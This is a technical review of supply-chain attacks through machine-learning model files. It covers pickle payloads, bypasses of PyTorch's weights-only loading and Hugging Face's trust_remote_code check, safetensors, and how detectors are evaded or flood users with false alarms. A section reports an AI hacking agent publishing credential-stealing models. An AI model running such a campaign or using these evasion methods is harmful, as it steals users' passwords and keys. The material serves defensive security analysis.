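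They also uploaded samples to Hugging Face. The hub's version of PickleScan marked the package and external-module samples as suspicious because it did not recognise the imports. The other four scanners did not flag those samples, and none of the five flagged the replaced-module sample.

Another set of 15 samples tested ways of hiding the payload. Scrambling the payload's code, which helped ordinary malware evade antivirus engines, made these files easier to detect. The scrambled code needed a special tool to run, which the pickle had to import. ClamAV and the hub's PickleScan flagged the import, and weights-only loading blocked it even in the replaced-module attack.

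### Testing the replaced-module attack

Weights-only loading has the same weakness as a rule that allows programs by file name. It recognises a permitted class by its name, so the replaced-module attack can substitute a different class with the same name. But the attack is less of a threat to weights-only loading than the figure of 39 in 1,000 suggests, because the victim must first install the attacker's package. Python packages can run code during installation or when a program imports them, so an attacker who has got this far can steal passwords or open a reverse shell without using a model. PickleBall (Kellas et al.) assumes that nobody has altered the library code on the user's machine.

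An attacker might still have a reason to split an attack this way, because a scanner that examines only the package or only the model may find less evidence of an attack. The package contains an altered class but no password stealer, and the model contains the payload but names only a permitted class. Pradhan and colleagues did not test whether scanners for Python packages would catch the altered class, which should look suspicious because the original never runs text as code.

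Some users install packages because a model's repository lists them as required. Pradhan and colleagues found such lists in 31 of the 3,000 most popular text-generation repositories, or about 1%. They recommend that hubs examine every one, which a hub could do for this kind of model because the lists are so rare.

They also patched weights-only loading to check whether each permitted standard module comes from Python's own folder or from the folder for installed packages, which in effect adds a path rule to the name rule. The patched loader stopped all 1,000 replaced-module files and refused no additional harmless models. It would be less reliable against an attacker who knew about the patch, because the attacker's package, once running, could alter the patch or PyTorch itself.

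### A flaw in the restricted loader

Pradhan and colleagues believed theirs was the first attack to get past weights-only loading. But Ji'an Zhou had already found a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a model file run an attacker's code in this mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists it as affecting PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. This was a more direct failure of the loader, since the attack described in the advisory does not require the victim to install anything or change any setting.

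Zhou, in a report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, points out that PyTorch's documentation had described weights-only loading as safe. Careful users had turned it on for that reason. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6, which also made this mode the default. Anyone who relies on the default therefore has the fix, but users who turned the mode on in an older version and never updated still lack it.

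A restricted loader can have flaws, just as permitted programs on an ordinary computer can. A flaw in the loader is easier to fix than a blocklist, because one update blocks every malicious file that relies on that flaw. But the update has to reach every user's machine. A company can reduce this risk by refusing to use old versions of PyTorch to load models, and by running the loader in a confined process in case it has another flaw.

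### Signing model files

A publisher can sign a model the same way as a program, by signing the hashes of its files with a private key. Users then check the signature before loading the model, as with the publisher rule in application allowlisting. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not whether they are safe.

Signing can protect users when someone tampers with a trusted publisher's models. Ohayon and colleagues describe how attackers could use a leaked access key to upload malicious files in a well-known company's name. If the company stores its signing key separately, the attackers can replace a model but can't sign the replacement. This works only if users' software rejects unsigned models, because otherwise the attackers can leave the signature out. If they also steal the signing key, they can sign the replacement, and users are as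 exposed as Bit9's customers were.

Signing does not protect users from a malicious publisher who signs files with their own key. The Mir2k attacker could have signed the trojans this way, and the signatures would have been valid. A user who took a valid signature as a sign of safety would have been worse off than with no signature at all.

A useful list of trusted publishers is also harder to make for models than for programs, because people constantly modify and republish each other's models. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that other people had trained further and published with an extra pickle. The original developer's signature doesn't cover these versions, so anyone who trusts only the original developers can't use them. Trusting every publisher with a valid signature gives hardly any protection. A company can avoid this choice by examining the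 models it needs and signing them itself.

A list of approved hashes may be simpler still. Maintaining one for ordinary programs takes a lot of work because they need frequent security updates, but a model's weights seldom do. Flaws are usually in the libraries that load the model, which developers can fix without changing the model file. A company can therefore examine a model once, record its hash and use that exact file for years.

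## Removing executable code from document and model formats

A restricted loader limits what a pickle can do, but the pickle is still a program. Another approach is to store models in a format that can't contain a program. The closest precedent is Microsoft Office, whose documents carried programs that most users didn't know about. Microsoft relied on warnings and optional settings for about 25 years before it blocked these programs by default in files from the internet.

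### Programs inside documents

A macro is a series of commands that an application carries out for the user, such as formatting a table. By the 1990s some macro languages were as complex as general programming languages, as Muttik explains in *Throwback Thursday* (1999). A macro that could change files could also copy itself from one document to another, which made it a virus. Unlike Word, the older spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 let macros reach files only through the menus, so users would have seen the infection happen on their screens.

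The researcher Joel McNamara wrote the first real macro virus in December 1994, as a demonstration, and kept it secret. Concept, by an unknown author, followed in the summer of 1995. That September, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that Microsoft had unwittingly sent Concept to hardware manufacturers on a CD-ROM. By late 1997, Concept reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022). Muttik counted about 5,000 macro viruses in 1999. One of them, Melissa, emailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book and overloaded mail servers worldwide.

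Before macro viruses, antivirus scanners could skip documents because only executable programs and the startup sectors of disks could carry a virus. O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses* describes how scanners then had to check nearly everything. In February 1996, the security bulletin *Winword Macro Viruses* advised people to scan every new Word document before opening it, just as they scanned programs.

Macros were also hard to find. An Office document was organised like a small disk, with its own directory, and could contain other documents, which could contain more. PowerPoint compressed the documents inside its files. Scanner developers therefore wrote their own parsers, and ran into a problem that now affects model scanners, which is that two programs can interpret the same file differently. Word 6 and 7 looked for macros only if a particular bit in the file was set to 1. Office 97 ignored this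 bit and looked for the macros themselves, so one version of Word could find macros in a document where another found none.

### Warnings and the Enable Content button

Word 7.0a was the first Microsoft application with a built-in macro warning, according to Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1999). *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence* (Lagadec, 2019) describes what followed. Office 97 asked users whether to enable macros, and Office 2000, XP and 2003 disabled unsigned macros by default. From about 2004 to 2013, attackers mostly exploited bugs in Office instead of using macros.

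The stricter default was probably not the only reason. Check Point Research points out that crime had become a business, and that a macro couldn't record keystrokes or steal card details from web traffic. Attackers later realised that a macro could download and start an ordinary program that did those things.

They still needed the user's permission, but Office 2010 had made this easier to get. It showed users the document first, with a single button above it for enabling macros, so attackers could use the document to persuade them to click. In 2014, Szappanos's *VBA is not dead!* described a blurred bank report with instructions for making it readable and an arrow pointing to the button. Szappanos had found at least 75 variants of such malware since the end of January. Five years later, Lagadec put the number of phishing emails with macros at hundreds of thousands a day.

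A person could usually recognise these documents at once, but antivirus engines often missed them. Check Point Research wrote a program that extracted text from the documents' pictures and searched it for phrases such as "enable macros". The program collected hundreds of thousands of malicious documents, many of which no engine on VirusTotal detected at the time. Attackers responded by altering the pictures slightly so that the program could not extract the text, although people could still read it. Check Point Research then improved detection considerably by cleaning up each picture before extracting the text and by accepting near matches.

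Office 2016 added a setting that let companies block macros altogether, as Martin (2016) reported in *Throwback Thursday*, but it was off by default. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* notes that small businesses and home users could not easily turn it on.

Since 2007, Word has saved ordinary documents as .docx files, which can't contain macros. But Word still opened older .doc files and a separate format for documents with macros, so attackers could keep using those.

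### The 2022 block

Macros were a major route for malware by early 2022. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites a report by the security company Expel, which found that 82% of the incidents it classed as leading up to ransomware had started with either a macro-enabled Word document or a zipped JavaScript file.

On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. It began releasing the change to preview users in April, briefly withdrew it in July, and resumed the release later that month. The new warning has no button for enabling macros. It links to an article that explains the danger and gives a four-step procedure that includes saving the file, opening its properties and ticking a box marked "unblock". People can still run a macro they need, but an attacker now has to persuade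 them to follow several steps instead of clicking one button.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* compares email attacks in October 2021 and June 2022.

| Attachment | Change in use |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | about −66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | almost +175% |
| ISO disk images, a kind of container | over +150% |
| Windows shortcuts | +1,675% |
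| HTML files | more than doubled |

The rise in shortcuts looks dramatic because attackers had hardly used them before. HTML files were still uncommon in June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that the number of campaigns using macros written in VBA, Office's main macro language, fell from just under 70 in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022.

These figures don't measure the effect of the finished block, because they end before Microsoft resumed the rollout. Some of the decline must have come from attackers preparing for the change. Early in 2022 Microsoft had also disabled Excel's older macro language, which it had kept for decades so that old spreadsheets would work. Individual groups can also shift the numbers. Use of the older language jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware sent more email. But other observers also saw attackers change methods. In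 June 2022, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC Ireland, 2022) warned of malware in disk images, shortcuts and HTML attachments, and linked this to the new treatment of macros.

Container files appealed to attackers because Office's macro block applies only to documents with the Mark of the Web, a label Windows attaches to downloaded files. When someone downloaded a disk image, Windows labelled the image but not the document inside it. The user still had to enable the macros, but could do so with a single click, as before the block. A container could also hold a shortcut or a program, in which case the attacker didn't need Office.

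Blocking macros therefore left attackers with other routes, but it may still have reduced the harm. Check Point Research argues that many criminals sending macro malware had little skill and resented every extra expense, so some might give up. Proofpoint's percentages don't show whether the total number of attacks fell.

### How safetensors stores a model

Hugging Face created safetensors as a replacement for pickle. Whereas Office blocks macros that remain in the file, safetensors has no place for instructions. A file consists of a number giving the length of the header, the header itself, and the weights. The header is text in JSON, a common format for structured data. This is the complete header for a model with two small tensors:

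```
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
```

`F32` means that each number takes up 32 bits, or four bytes. The first tensor has two rows of three numbers, which makes 24 bytes, and the second has two numbers, which makes eight. The offsets show where each tensor starts and ends, counting from the end of the header. The whole file is 160 bytes long:

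| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | The length of the header, 120 |
| 9–128 | The header |
| 129–152 | The six numbers in `weight` |
| 153–160 | The two numbers in `bias` |

To load the file, the loader:

1. reads the first eight bytes to find out where the header ends;
2. reads the header;
3. checks that each tensor's shape and number type match the space between its offsets;
4. checks that the tensors follow one another without gaps or overlaps, and that the last one ends at the end of the file;
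5. passes the numbers to the machine-learning library.

The loader never looks up a function that the file names. The file can specify only the tensors' names, their shapes and a number type from a fixed list, along with optional text that the loader doesn't run. An allowlist is unnecessary because there are no imports to permit. The fourth step also stops an attacker from adding a program after the weights, as in the Mir2k files.

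An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loader, but a loader this simple has fewer places for bugs than one that interprets 68 opcodes and decompresses archives. The weights can still contain hidden malware, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but a safetensors file can't supply the program needed to extract and start it.

### Why people still upload pickles

Ohayon and colleagues report that people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Pickle-based files thus made up about 59% of the combined total.

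This probably overstates how often people load pickles. Many repositories contain both formats, and some of the pickles hold training settings that nobody needs to run the model. Upload counts also weight an unused model the same as one with millions of downloads. Still, some popular models are available only as pickles.

Pickle comes with Python, and many libraries have used it for years. Safetensors can't store a model's architecture, so people who switch to it can no longer send everything in one file. This matters little for a well-known type of language model, because the library that loads the weights already contains the code for the architecture, but it matters more for an unusual one.

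The history of .docx suggests that a safe format protects people only if their software rejects the unsafe one. An attacker chooses which files to upload and can leave out the safetensors version. Companies should find it easier to block all pickles than it was to block all macros, because businesses often depended on macros. A pickle's instructions usually just rebuild the model, and in most cases someone can convert the weights to safetensors.

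### Rebuilding a clean file

Conversion can also make an untrusted file safer. Some security products take apart each incoming Office document and remove its macros before it reaches the recipient, a technique called content disarm and reconstruction. The technique doesn't depend on identifying malicious macros, because it removes them all.

For a PyTorch model, the equivalent would be to:

1. load the file with a restricted loader, in an isolated environment;
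2. copy the tensors into a new safetensors file;
3. check that the new model gives the same outputs as the old one;
4. delete the original.

Any malicious instructions are deleted with the pickle, even if no scanner would have recognised them. The first step is the riskiest because it opens the untrusted file. It also fails on models that the restricted loader rejects, which are often the ones people most need to convert. A company could open these with an ordinary loader in a sandbox, but a payload could then run and tamper with the converted weights.

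Rebuilding a model file copies its weights unchanged, so any malware hidden in them remains. It also changes the file's hash and invalidates the publisher's signature, so whoever rebuilds the file has to sign the new one. If a hub rebuilt each file once for everyone, its users would have to trust the hub instead of the original publisher.

Düzgün has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that rebuilds GGUF files without changing the weights. It covers four places where data can hide. Attackers have used two of them, and Düzgün demonstrated the other two in a laboratory. Bytes after the last tensor are easy to remove because no loader reads them. The chat template is harder because the model needs it. A tool can copy the template from the original developer's model, but if the new publisher changed the template for a good reason, the rebuilt model may work less well.

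### Code that comes with the weights

If the user's library doesn't support a model's architecture, the code for it has to come from elsewhere, and many model repositories include it as Python files. Hugging Face's libraries have a setting called `trust_remote_code` that controls whether this code can run. If the setting is off and the repository contains custom code, the library stops, gives the user a link to the code and explains how to allow it. The user is supposed to read the code before allowing it to run.

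Allowing a model's custom code to run is like clicking the old button that enabled macros in a document. The user wants the model to work and can consent by typing a few words, and the attacker can put instructions for doing so on the model's page. Storing the weights in safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the library can run the custom code before it reads the weights.

An attacker can also ask the user to run a file directly, without involving the setting. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository the company found on 7 May 2026 that imitated an OpenAI model. Its page copied OpenAI's text almost word for word, but added instructions to download everything and run a script. The script printed fake training results while it fetched a hidden command from a public website. On Windows,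 this eventually installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

Before Hugging Face removed the repository, it reached first place on the site's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories from another account. Five of these had "GGUF" in their names, so choosing them for that format would not have made a user safer.

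### Bypassing the consent setting

The consent setting can also fail without any mistake by the user. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in Hugging Face's Diffusers library that let a repository run its code even though the user had not turned on `trust_remote_code`. Diffusers is a library for models that generate images, video and audio, and it has about seven million downloads a month. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, about three months before Zaban and Shani published their account in July 2026.

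Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. It first downloaded the files and checked whether they included custom code. It then read the configuration again, decided which code to load, and loaded it without repeating the check. Anything that made the second stage find code that the first had missed would bypass the setting. Three entries in the public list of software flaws cover five ways to do this:

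- In one case, the two stages used different rules for recognising custom code. A file with a certain name looked harmless to the check, but the second stage ran it.
- In another, the attacker changed the repository between two download requests, after the check had passed.
- The third entry covers three related cases. In one, the code came from a second repository, while the check looked only at the first. In the other two, the model was already in a folder on the user's computer, so the library skipped the download stage and the check with it.

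The second method needs precise timing, because the gap between the requests was only about 0.3 seconds. An attacker couldn't time the change to catch a chosen victim, but could repeatedly change a popular repository and change it back. If 100,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, one download would start every 0.86 seconds, and each attempt would catch somebody about a third of the time.

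GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), the record for this flaw, lists a demonstration of the attack but no known use by criminals. Zaban and Shani also found a similar weakness in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. In this case the user has agreed to run the repository's code, but an attacker can replace that code between the first request and the request that downloads it. The library prints a warning and runs the new code anyway. Users can prevent this by specifying the exact version of the repository they have examined.

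The failure with local folders is much like the one with disk images. In both, the protection depended on recognising that a file came from the internet, and an extra step on the way to the user removed that protection. Hugging Face repaired diffusers by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. A restricted loader works on the same principle, checking each import as it carries it out.

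### A campaign by an AI agent

The AI agent that JFrog caught publishing password-stealing models in November 2026 also relied on repository code. JFrog attributes the campaign with high confidence to ARTEX, an offensive hacking agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

According to ThreatRoundup, the agent published a fake version of a small Llama model on 24 November. The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files, which would run if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. Two pickles contained the same code, which weights-only loading would have blocked, and the chat template contained another attempt to run code. The attacker was therefore still using pickle, along with other ways to run code.

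The code collected passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded the model, then uploaded them to a repository on Hugging Face. The agent became the first victim when it tested the model fourteen seconds after publishing it, uploading its own OpenAI key, its database password and a list of its tasks. JFrog could identify the agent from that upload.

The agent then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a loader handled them. Five hours after the first model, it published a fake Mistral model that had no weights and searched for the settings of what looks like one particular system for running models. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because the repository had no pickle files for a pickle scanner to examine. JFrog found no data from real victims.

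A hub could flag repositories that have custom code but no weights. This would cause some false alarms, because diffusers lets people take the code from one repository and the weights from another. Scanning the Python files would be more direct. It is also closer to the original antivirus problem than scanning a pickle, because Python code has loops and conditions and may read files or use the network for many legitimate reasons.

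The stolen data went to Hugging Face, which a computer that downloads models has to reach, so blocking connections to unfamiliar websites would not have stopped the theft. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such computers download from the site but not upload to it. A company can also avoid running most code from model repositories by choosing models in safetensors format whose architecture its library already includes. For the few models that need their own code, someone has to read the code, and the company should then use only the version that person read.

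## Machine-learning detectors and false alarms

Signatures, blocklists and allowlists all depend on people deciding what to put on them. A machine-learning detector works out its own rule from examples. To build one, developers:

1. collect files that they know to be harmless or malicious;
2. describe each file with a set of numbers, called features, such as its size or how often each byte value occurs;
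3. train a classifier, a program that looks for combinations of features that separate the two groups;
4. decide how suspicious a new file must look before the detector flags it.

Antivirus companies turned to classifiers because new malware was arriving faster than analysts could study it. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure of more than 680,000 new samples a day at VirusTotal, some of which were repacked versions of older malware. A classifier may recognise a sample that no signature covers, and many can do so without running it. Companies that sold such products were soon worth billions of dollars.

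### Classifiers that learned the packer

A malware classifier learns whatever features separate the malicious files from the harmless ones in its training examples, and those features may have nothing to do with harm. Aghakhani and colleagues suspected that many classifiers were just detecting packers.

Researchers first trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs, and it flagged many harmless programs that were packed. They then trained another classifier on harmless programs packed with one group of packers and malware packed with a different group. This classifier passed everything packed with the first group and flagged everything packed with the second, whatever the program did.

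Error rates were fairly low when the researchers used the same packers for harmless programs and malware. Packers leave some traces of the original program that the classifier could use, such as the headers of files stored inside it. But the classifier worked less well on unfamiliar packers. The researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data, then tested the classifier on programs packed with it. The false-alarm rate was 44% for tElock, 47% for PECompact and 83% for kkrunchy. A classifier trained on all the packers in their laboratory collection missed 42% of the packed malware they had collected from real use. They also wrote a packer that encrypted the whole program with a strong cipher, and the classifier could not tell harmless programs from malware at all when both were packed with it.

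Commercial products had the same problem. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with Themida, which legitimate companies use to protect their software, and submitted them to VirusTotal. They looked at six engines that relied on machine learning and did not run the files. At least five of the six flagged 553 of the programs.

Packing is weak evidence of malware. In files that a security company collected from its customers, about 75% of the malware was packed, but so were up to 50% of the harmless programs. On these figures, knowing that a program is packed may raise the odds that it is malicious by a factor of only 1.5.

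False alarms can also spread from one detector to another, because researchers often use VirusTotal's verdicts to label their training files. If VirusTotal's engines flag harmless packed programs, those programs enter the training data as malware, and classifiers trained on that data learn the same error.

### Changing the verdict without changing the program

An attacker who knows which features a classifier associates with harmless files can add them to malware. Aghakhani and colleagues looked for byte sequences that were more common in harmless programs and inserted them into malware that their classifier had detected, and the classifier passed the new versions. Other researchers got well-known malware past Cylance, a commercial antivirus engine, by adding text from an online game. This was awkward to fix because games are often packed and look suspicious, so an engine that stopped treating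 their text as a sign that a file is harmless might flag many real games.

A detector can defend itself against some of these attacks by ignoring bytes that the program never uses. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021), in *Malware Makeover*, therefore changed the instructions that do run. When the attacker has a copy of the classifier, their method works as follows:

1. Choose one of the functions in the malware.
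2. Rewrite its instructions in a randomly chosen way that doesn't change what they do.
3. Calculate whether this moves the classifier's verdict towards "harmless".
4. Keep the new version if it does, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat with the other functions until the classifier passes the program or a time limit runs out.

The attack often succeeded close to 100% of the time against three neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, and up to 85% of the time against some commercial antivirus products. Viruses had rewritten their own instructions since the 1990s, but Lucas and colleagues found that random rewriting was not enough to fool the networks. The attack had to use the classifier's own calculations to guide the changes. Some defences stopped more than 80% of the attempts, though an attacker who knew about them might get around them.

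### Classifiers that go out of date

Malware changes, so a classifier trained on old samples gradually becomes worse at recognising new ones. Cross-validation, a common way of testing classifiers, can hide this decline. Researchers divide their files into equal parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If they divide the files at random, the classifier can learn from malware that appeared after the samples in its test, perhaps even a later version of the same malware. *TESSERACT* (2024) shows that this inflates the results. It also describes a second bias. If the harmless files and the malware come from different years, the classifier may learn to distinguish files by their age rather than by whether they are malicious.

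*LAMDA* (2025) measures the decline in detector accuracy on Android apps, using apps from 2016–2017 and 2018–2025 that were kept out of the training data. Accuracy fell as the gap between training and testing grew, mainly because the detectors missed more malware. The false-alarm rate stayed low, probably because harmless apps had changed less. The decline was smaller on another collection of apps, so a detector's useful life depends on the files it scans.

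### Counting opcodes in a pickle

SafePickle, the detector that Ohayon and colleagues built, applies this approach to model files. It lists the opcodes in a pickle without running them, and calculates the share that each type of opcode makes up:

*f*ᵢ = *count*ᵢ / total number of opcodes

The 62-byte pickle described at the beginning has 20 instructions. Seven are MEMOIZE (35%), four are SHORT_BINUNICODE (20%), and the other nine opcodes occur once each (5%). These frequencies are the classifier's only features.

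Ohayon and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier, and a random forest did best on their own files. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which classifies a file through a series of tests, such as whether the frequency of a particular opcode is above 2%. Each tree is trained on a different random selection of the data, and the forest combines their results.

Ohayon and colleagues trained and tested it on their collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files. They report an F1 score of 90%. F1 combines two questions: how many of the malicious files the detector caught, and how many of its alarms were right. The formula is

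F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed malicious files)

They then tested the same classifier on the PickleBall collection, which was not in its training data. The table compares the results with PickleScan's. The last row is calculated from the rates in the first two. The second test has a range because the number of malicious files in it is uncertain.

| | SafePickle, own collection | SafePickle, PickleBall collection | PickleScan, PickleBall collection |
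|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 87.5% | 93% | 97% |
| Harmless files accepted | 97% | 61% | 93% |
| F1 as reported | 90% | 81% | 87% |
| F1 for malicious files, recalculated | 82% | 56–59% | 87% |

The first two reported scores for SafePickle are too generous. Its percentages on the first collection fit a test of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which it caught 14 and accepted 126. That gives an F1 of 82% for detecting malicious files. The reported 90% averages this with the 98% F1 for recognising harmless files. The existing scanners were scored only on detecting malicious files, so the comparison favours SafePickle. The 81% on the PickleBall collection doesn't follow from the other two rates by either method.

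SafePickle did worse than PickleScan on the PickleBall files even if the 81% is correct. It wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. When Ohayon and colleagues trained the random forest on part of the PickleBall collection instead, it accepted 96% of the harmless files in the rest. The opcodes could therefore separate harmless files from malicious ones within each collection, but a rule learned from one collection did not work well on the other. Antivirus classifiers had the same trouble with packers missing from their training data.

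### Why frequencies are fragile

Opcode frequencies have one advantage over a blocklist. An attacker who replaces a well-known dangerous function with an obscure one changes only the name in the pickle, so the frequencies stay the same. But for the same reason, the classifier can't distinguish a pickle that calls a dangerous function from one that uses the same opcodes to call a harmless one.

It must therefore rely on other differences between the groups, such as, possibly, length. Many malicious pickles do almost nothing except start the payload, whereas an ordinary model's pickle rebuilds many tensors. The fake language model that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, for example, had a pickle with a single call. If the training data contain many such files, the classifier may partly be learning to recognise pickles without a real model in them, much as the antivirus classifiers learned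 to recognise packers.

An attacker could evade a detector that relies on opcode frequencies by putting the payload in a full-sized model. Suppose a malicious pickle has 60 opcodes and three of them are calls, or 5% of the total. If the attacker adds the same three calls to a pickle with 5,940 routine opcodes, they make up only 0.05%. The payload does the same thing, but a decision tree that looks for a call frequency above 1% would now miss it. The pickle's length doesn't affect an import scanner in this way, because the scanner needs to find a forbidden name only once.

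Counting calls instead of measuring their frequency would not help much. Ordinary PyTorch models also make calls, typically one or more per tensor, so three extra calls among hundreds would hardly stand out.

Antivirus developers had already tried counting instructions in the decryption routines of polymorphic viruses. According to Skulason, this worked best on viruses that wrote long routines with only a few, unusual kinds of junk instruction, but a virus writer could choose different kinds. Pickles have the same problem, because the attacker writes the file and can add as many harmless opcodes as necessary. Ohayon and colleagues leave resistance to this kind of manipulation for future work.

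In a test on nine files built with published evasion techniques, SafePickle detected all nine. But the test included no harmless files in the same unusual formats, so a detector that flagged every unusual file would have had the same score.

### Learning normal behaviour

*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes DynaHug, a classifier trained only on the behavior of harmless models. It loads a model in a sandbox, records which system calls the model makes and how often, and flags the model if its calls differ too much from those of the harmless ones. Padding a pickle with routine opcodes should do little to hide a payload from DynaHug, because these opcodes cause few system calls.

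Models for different tasks behave differently when they load, so DynaHug has a separate classifier for each task, such as generating text. Nambiar and colleagues report F1 scores of up to 99.6% in tests on more than 25,000 models.

When Ali and Case tested DynaHug on the PickleBall collection, it flagged all 336 files, including the 252 harmless ones. They attribute this to its training on text-generation models, which made models for other tasks look abnormal. DynaHug is designed to use a classifier that matches the model's task, so the test did not match its intended use. But a hub receives models for every task, and many are mislabeled or unlabeled. In another test, DynaHug gave every file the same score, including a harmless PyTorch model. The classifier may also have learned features of the computer its developers used to run the training models.

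The choice of training models is another weakness. Nambiar and colleagues used the models with the most likes on Hugging Face, reasonably assuming that these are less likely to be malicious. But someone probably inflated the likes of the fake OpenAI repository, and an attacker could do the same for a model with unusual behaviour so that the next version of the classifier learns to accept it.

### How rare malicious models are

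Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if nearly all the files it checks are harmless. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, provide numbers for a calculation. Their tool, MalHug, ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face and found 91 malicious models among the 705,991 it examined. Suppose these were all the malicious models there, and that a scanner is right 99% of the time about both kinds of file:

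1. It catches 99% of the 91 malicious models, or about 90.
2. It wrongly flags 1% of the 705,900 harmless ones, or 7,059.
3. Of its 7,149 alarms, 90 are correct, which is one in 79.

Checking the alarms at ten minutes each would take almost 1,200 hours. Excluding the 133,058 repositories that contained no model improves the result slightly, but still only one alarm in 65 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless model in 8,000.

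SafePickle would do worse than this hypothetical scanner. If 0.013% of files were malicious, as among the models MalHug examined, only about one in 270 of SafePickle's alarms would be correct at the error rates it achieved on its own collection. Its F1 score looks much better because 11% of its test files were malicious.

Other researchers have found higher or lower rates of malicious models. The last column shows how many alarms would be correct with the same 99% scanner.

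| Search | Malicious | Examined | Share | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 14 | 12,973 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 10 |
| Ali and Case, Hugging Face, spring 2026 | 41 | 105,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 27 |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 23 | 77,974 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 35 |
| Zhao and colleagues (MalHug) | 91 | 705,991 | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 79 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 5 | 3,273,389 | 1 in 655,000 | 1 in 6,600 |

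The searches covered different things. Düzgün reports malicious chat templates and programs hidden at the end of GGUF files, so the five repositories don't show how many malicious pickles were on the hub. Digregorio and colleagues ran only PyTorch and Keras models, and only as far as loading them. Zhao and colleagues included researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm. Each count also leaves out whatever the search missed, so the real shares are probably higher. But even if there were ten times as many malicious models as MalHug found, only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

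Real scanners have produced similar results. When Ali and Case ran four static scanners together, only one alarm in 71 was correct.

Ohayon and colleagues estimate that 98% of the files flagged on Hugging Face are harmless, which would mean that one alarm in 50 is correct. They don't explain how they arrived at this number, but it may come from MalHug. Zhao and colleagues list 3,853 uses of suspicious functions in pickles, of which 3,775, or 98%, were `getattr`. They inspected how the pickles used it and found no attacks. If this is the source, the 98% is the share of suspicious function uses that were `getattr` in 2024, not the share of Hugging Face's current alarms that are false.

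### Checking the alarms with a second tool

A second detector can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the 7,149 files flagged in the calculation above go to another scanner that is also right 99% of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to the first one's. It would flag only about 71 of the 7,059 harmless files and 89 of the 90 malicious ones, so more than half of the remaining alarms would be correct.

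Requiring two scanners of the same type to agree is unlikely to reduce false alarms. Ali and Case found that ModelScan and PickleScan flagged the same 16 harmless files in the PickleBall collection, so requiring both to agree would have removed none of these false alarms. ModelScan had flagged the files because they used `getattr`. ModelShield, which monitors what a model does, flagged none of the 16. A hub could therefore scan everything with a fast static tool and run only the flagged files in a sandbox. This would save time, but the hub would miss any malicious file that the static tool had passed, and it would clear any flagged file whose payload did nothing during the test.

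### An update that disabled working computers

When software acts on false alarms automatically, the harm goes beyond the time spent checking them. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released update 5958, a routine update to its list of known malware. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) warned that on computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the update wrongly identified `svchost.exe`, a part of Windows, as malicious. Microsoft (2010) told customers that once McAfee's software quarantined the file, the computer would restart repeatedly and might crash.

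According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, McAfee's management program, which companies used to distribute updates, appears to have spread the faulty update faster. It could not distribute the correction because the affected computers had lost their network connection. eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* quotes McAfee as saying that the update had passed its quality testing. McAfee also said that the problem did not affect companies that had left a certain scanning option at its default setting, which was off.

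A false alarm about a model file should do less damage than the antivirus false alarms of 2010, whose worst effects arose because the software could remove part of the operating system. Hugging Face only displays a warning, and can correct it for everyone at once. If a company's software deletes a model by mistake, the service that uses the model stops working, but the computer still starts and can download the model again.

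Hub users may also stop paying attention to warnings over time. Lucas and colleagues point out that an attacker could encourage this by making harmless files look malicious, so that people ignore the detector or turn it off. On a hub, anyone could do this by uploading harmless models that use suspicious-looking functions.

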